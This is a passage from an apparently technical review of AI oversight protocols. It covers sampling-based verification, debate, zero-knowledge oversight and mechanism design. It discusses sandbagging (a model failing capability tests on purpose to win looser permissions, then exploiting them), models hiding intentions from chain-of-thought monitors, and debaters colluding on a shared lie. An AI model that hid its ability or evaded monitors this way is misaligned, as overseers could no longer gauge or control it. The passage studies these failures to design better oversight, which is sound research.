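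2. Using a standard cryptographic protocol, the prover shows that it knows a list with this fingerprint and that the computation outputs "yes" when it receives the answers on the list. It does not send the list itself.
3. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to people. It accepts if every answer matches.

If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong, a sample of $2/\varepsilon$ answers misses all the wrong ones with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} \le e^{-2}$, or about 14 percent. If fewer are wrong, the output is still correct. For a computation whose output stays correct with up to 1 percent of answers wrong, the verifier asks 200 questions. With 299, it would accept a false claim less than 5 percent of the time, ignoring the tiny chance that the prover breaks the cryptography. These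 numbers are the same whether the full computation requires ten thousand human answers or a million. Doubly efficient debate needs only one question when every question has a fixed answer. Dropping the second debater raises the number of questions to a few hundred, but the detection probability no longer depends on anyone's skill at finding flaws.

Another of their protocols works even against a prover with unlimited computing power, which could break the cryptography. The resources it needs depend on the computation's depth $D$, the length of its longest chain of steps. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the number of questions grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ and the verifier's computing time roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon\ell D + 1/\varepsilon$. If $\ell$ is a million questions, $D$ is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent, the protocol needs 100 questions but a million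 units of computing time, ignoring factors that the formulas leave out. Because a computation that tolerates 1 percent of wrong answers also tolerates 0.01 percent, the protocol can use the smaller figure, which cuts the computing time to about 20,000 units but raises the number of questions to 10,000.

If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover must also send a checksum of each batch of answers at the start. Without the checksums, it could wait to see which entries the verifier requested and then choose among several slightly different lists.

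Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that needs only one question to the oracle, provided the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so comparing them at one random point almost certainly exposes a prover whose answers do not fit the oracle. The oracle has to answer at that point even though it is usually not one of the computation's real questions. The protocol therefore suits databases better than human judgement, because someone who holds a whole database can calculate the polynomial's value at any point, while a person asked for a judgement cannot.

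### What the verifier has to know instead

With these protocols, the verifier needs to know how robust the computation is instead of how good an opponent is. It detects cheating with probability $1-(1-f)^q$, where $q$ is the number of questions and $f$ is the smallest fraction of answers that a cheating prover has to falsify. A verifier that overestimates $f$ makes the same kind of mistake as a judge who overrates an opponent. If $f$ is at least 1 percent, asking 299 questions catches a cheat at least 95 percent of the time, but if falsifying one answer in 10,000 is enough, the same number of questions catches the cheat only 3 percent of the time.

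Many questions are not robust. Chen and colleagues introduce their problem with a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct, so a single false answer can change the result. They suggest that taking the majority answer from several people may make such tasks robust, and leave a formal account to later work. Majority voting doesn't help much with the contract. If the contract has 1,000 passages and nine people judge each one, a cheating prover can get one bad passage through by falsifying five of the 9,000 answers. The tolerance is therefore below 1 in 1,800, and the protocol needs at least 3,600 questions, more than three per passage.

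The prover's own ability matters when its claim is true. It has to carry out the whole computation and predict human judgement, as in doubly efficient debate, and the verifier rejects if even one sampled answer is wrong. A prover that predicts 99.9 percent of answers correctly would fail a sample of 299 answers in 26 percent of cases, and the verifier couldn't tell it from a dishonest prover. This would happen even though errors this rare could not change the output of a computation that tolerates errors in 1 percent of answers.

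The verifier also needs a description of the computation. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks that nobody knows how to carry out even in principle, which are the tasks people would most like a superhuman system to do.

All of these protocols treat people's answers as correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead consider a person who questions a single language model and may make mistakes when checking its replies. The person accepts the model's claim once enough checks have passed and rejects it as soon as one fails. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim, whatever the model's strategy or ability. To get this guarantee, someone must supply limits on how often each check passes a false claim and how often the person errs. The chance of accepting a true claim, however,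 depends on how reliably the model answers.

One of their examples is a conference schedule that may contain a conflict. Suppose a false schedule has at most a 95 percent chance of passing each check, allowing for human error. It takes 59 passes in a row to bring its chance of acceptance below 5 percent. If the model answers adequately 99 percent of the time and the person then checks correctly 99 percent of the time, a true schedule has only a 31 percent chance of passing all 59. If each check caught a false schedule half the time, five checks would be enough, and a true schedule would pass them all 90 percent of the time. The quality of the available checks therefore matters more here than the model's strength. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second model played the verifier, so they did not measure how reliable people are.

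### When the judge can play the opponent

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) asked whether a prover can convince a verifier of a conclusion about confidential data, such as medical records, without revealing the data. They proved that this is impossible in general when the computation consults an oracle. They extended the result to debate by turning the debate into a protocol with one prover, in which the verifier runs the honest opponent's strategy itself and then rules as the judge would have.

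This works under the following conditions:

- The debate has an honest strategy for the opponent that defeats every cheating prover the guarantee covers.
- The strategy uses only the question, the oracle and the messages in the debate, and not the prover's confidential data.
- The strategy runs in polynomial time. The verifier takes on the opponent's work, so its running time and its number of questions are each the judge's plus the opponent's.

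The new protocol has the same soundness error as the debate. Its completeness only requires that a true claim win against the honest opponent, whereas a debate normally has to guarantee that a true claim wins against every opponent.

Doubly efficient debate meets these conditions, but the resulting protocol loses the debate's appeal because the verifier takes over the opponent's role and has to work through the whole computation itself. If it cannot predict what people would say, it may have to ask them every question in the computation. Chiesa and colleagues' result therefore doesn't make the second debater redundant. An honest opponent in this kind of debate does work that the judge could do in principle but not in practice, and a weak opponent leaves some of that work undone.

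The argument does not apply directly to prover-estimator debate, where the estimator's strategy depends on the prover's. Applying it takes far fewer resources in the October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues, where an ordinary program can often replace the opponent.

Chiesa and colleagues also propose an alternative that needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation. Whoever answers the questions put to the oracle signs each answer digitally. The prover then demonstrates, without revealing the answers, that it holds a complete record of the computation in which every answer has a valid signature. The verifier asks no questions and trusts the signer instead. This suits a laboratory that signs its measurements, but it is less attractive for human judgement. The prover cannot sign its own predictions of what people would say, so people would have to answer every question in the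 computation.

### Rules that do not depend on beliefs

The other response keeps several agents and looks for rules that do not require the designer to know much about them. Even Shin's arbitrator, who cannot tell how much each party knows, relies on probabilities of how well informed they are. Economists had worked on one version of this problem for two decades. In *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris asked which mechanisms work regardless of what the participants believe about each other.

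They found that in many settings the answer is that each participant must do best by telling the truth, whatever private information the others have, as long as the others are truthful too. A sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid meets this condition if bidders know what the item is worth to them. The seller doesn't need to estimate what the bidders think of their rivals.

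This is still a partial standard, because other equilibria may exist. Robust implementation requires the right outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the participants believe. Rationalizable implementation drops the assumption that participants reach an equilibrium. It starts from all possible actions, removes every action that is not a best reply under any belief about what the others will do, and repeats this with the actions that remain. The outcome must be right for every combination of surviving actions. This guarantee would be valuable for debate because training may stop before it reaches an equilibrium. It would still assume that debaters avoid actions that could never be in their interest.

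These definitions allow for any beliefs, but the standard models assume that participants can take any action the mechanism offers. Bergemann and colleagues dropped that assumption in September 2026.

### Ability that an agent can hide but not fake

In the model, an agent's type covers its capabilities as well as what it wants and believes. The designer first observes some indication of the type, such as a test score or the agent's behaviour in training, and sets rewards or permissions based on it. The agent then receives its information and acts.

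An agent can imitate another type only if it can pass every test that the other type can. It can therefore imitate a weaker type by failing tests on purpose, but it can't imitate a stronger one. Bergemann and colleagues treat capabilities as a kind of hard evidence, which an agent can withhold but not fabricate. The surgeon's file in the persuasion games is also hard evidence, but the surgeon wanted to look as good as possible, whereas an AI system may prefer to look weak.

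They prove a version of the revelation principle for this model, in which agents report their types truthfully and do as they are told. This requires deterring agents from combining a lie with disobedience, as well as from lying alone. For example, a model could deliberately fail a test of hacking ability, receive a lightly guarded environment as a result, and then hack it.

Deliberately underperforming on tests is called sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored worse after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. They add that a model can behave this way without understanding its situation. If developers retrain models when they detect misconduct, the misconduct that remains will tend to be hard to detect.

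### When tests reveal ability and when they do not

Their sandbagging example has a designer who tests an agent and then decides which actions to permit. The agent wants an action that differs from the right one by some bias. The result depends on how bias and ability go together:

- If abler agents are less biased, the designer does as well as if she knew each agent's ability and bias.
- If abler agents are more biased, the best she can do is to offer every agent the same set of permitted actions, and testing is futile.

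For example, an AI agent orders supplies for a company. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, and only the agent knows it. The company's loss is the square of the error. An agent with a bias of 10 wants to order 10 units too many. The best limit on orders by an agent with bias $b$ is $100-b$ units. The agent is equally likely to be able, meaning it can handle orders of any size, or weak, meaning it cannot handle orders above 80 units.

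Suppose first that the able agent has a bias of 10 and the weak one a bias of 30. The designer wants to limit the able agent to 90 units and the weak one to 70. The able agent prefers the higher limit, so it does its best on the test. The weak agent cannot pass, so each gets the limit the designer wants for it.

Now suppose the biases are reversed. The designer would like to limit the able agent to 70 units and let the weak one order as much as it can, up to 80. But the able agent can get the looser limit by failing the test on purpose. Any rule that gives agents more freedom for failing has this problem, so the best rule ignores the test and limits both agents to about 78 units.

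The designer in this example can only permit or forbid actions. If she could also reward passing the test, she could make the reward larger than the able agent's gain from looking weak, and the weak agent could not claim it. Bergemann and colleagues' general model allows such rewards. In training, a reward is just a number, so a large one need not cost money, but it only works on agents that care about it.

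### A judge who tests the debaters

Bergemann and colleagues' model suggests that a strong debater can pass for a weak one, though this is an inference, since they do not discuss a judge who estimates debaters' strength from tests. A debater that exposes a planted flaw has shown some skill, assuming it had not seen the answer before, but one that misses the flaw may be either weak or pretending to be.

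Suppose an opponent is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong opponent detects a planted flaw with probability 0.95 and a weak one with probability 0.1. If the opponent misses one planted flaw, a judge who assumes it tried will put the chance that it is strong at 5 percent. The correct figure is 37 percent if strong opponents deliberately fail half of these tests. If they always fail, it is 53 percent, which is so close to the initial 50 percent that the judge learns almost nothing from the test.

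Tests can support some of the assumptions behind debate better than others. Passing a test can show that an agent has the minimum competence that doubly efficient debate requires. Prover-estimator debate requires that the prover not be too strong for the estimator. Showing this takes an upper limit on the prover's ability, which no test score can provide if the prover may be holding back. A developer who trusts a prover's low score could give the estimator too little computing power.

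Passing a test doesn't guarantee effort later either. A reviewer could expose every planted flaw and still keep quiet about a real one. In the model's terms, it would have reported its type truthfully and then disobeyed, so the reward in the actual debate has to make reporting real flaws worthwhile.

A judge who tries to compensate for unequal strength gives debaters a further reason to hide their strength. Suppose two debaters are equally good, but one deliberately loses enough practice debates to be rated 200 Elo points lower. A judge who corrects for this gap multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-rated debater by about 3.2, so that debater wins 76 percent of the time when the two have equally good cases. Both debaters have this incentive, so the ratings would stop measuring strength once the judge used them this way.

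### Using agents to control each other

Several of Bergemann and colleagues' examples use one agent's knowledge to control another. In one, a weak monitor supervises a strong actor. The monitor does not know which action is right, but it can observe the actor's bias, for example by reading its chain of thought. If the actor's loss is $(a-\theta-b)^2$, where $a$ is its action, $\theta$ the right action and $b$ its bias, then charging it $2b$ per unit of $a$ cancels the bias:

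$$-(a-\theta-b)^2 - 2ba = -(a-\theta)^2 - 2b\theta - b^2.$$

The actor now does best by choosing $a=\theta$, although whoever set the charge did not know $\theta$. The monitor may also be biased and prefer a different charge. Bergemann and colleagues construct a set of reward schedules for the monitor to choose from. Whatever the two biases are, the monitor's only best choice leads the actor to take the right action, so the designer does not need to know either bias.

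A weak overseer can therefore control a stronger system without understanding its task, but it has to see the system's goals, which a debate judge usually cannot do. Reading the chain of thought may not be enough, since Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that training a model against a chain-of-thought monitor can teach it to hide its intentions.

In another example, two agents each take an action, and each one's reward depends partly on the other's action. Debaters' rewards also depend on each other, because debate is zero-sum. With suitable rewards, competition brings both agents close to the right action even though the designer does not know their biases. But she has to know how the biases are related, as she might if the agents were two copies of a model with the same unknown bias.

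The most general result concerns peer scoring, which uses agents' beliefs about each other. The mechanism treats each agent's report of its own type as a forecast of what the others will report, and scores the forecast for accuracy. If agents of different types have different beliefs about the others, and rewards are free and unlimited, the designer can bring about any outcome the agents are able to produce.

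In a simplified example with two debaters, a strong debater assigns a 90 percent probability to its opponent being strong too, while a weak one assigns 40 percent. A debater that claims to be weak is scored as if it had forecast 40 percent. Under squared-error scoring, falsely claiming to be weak raises a strong debater's expected penalty by $(0.9-0.4)^2 = 0.25$, provided that its opponent is truthful. If looking weak gains the debater 5 points, multiplying the penalty by anything above 20 makes honesty the better choice.

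To set this up, the judge has to know which beliefs each type holds. If strong and weak debaters both forecast a 60 percent chance, no multiplier helps. Bergemann and colleagues describe the result as a benchmark that might motivate more robust mechanisms, which depend less on the details of agents' beliefs, and cite Bergemann and Morris (2005).

Even with the right beliefs, honesty is not the only equilibrium of the simplified case. If both debaters always claim to be weak, each receives a penalty of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for its forecast of 40 percent. A strong debater that told the truth would be scored on a forecast of 90 percent and penalised 0.81. Neither gains by being honest alone, and a larger multiplier only strengthens the incentive to keep lying. Two copies of the same model might well settle on the same lie. The guarantees for sandbagging and peer scoring are partial because they only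 require the intended behaviour to be one equilibrium. Bergemann and colleagues leave robust full implementation to future work and expect that research on it could help deter collusion among agents.
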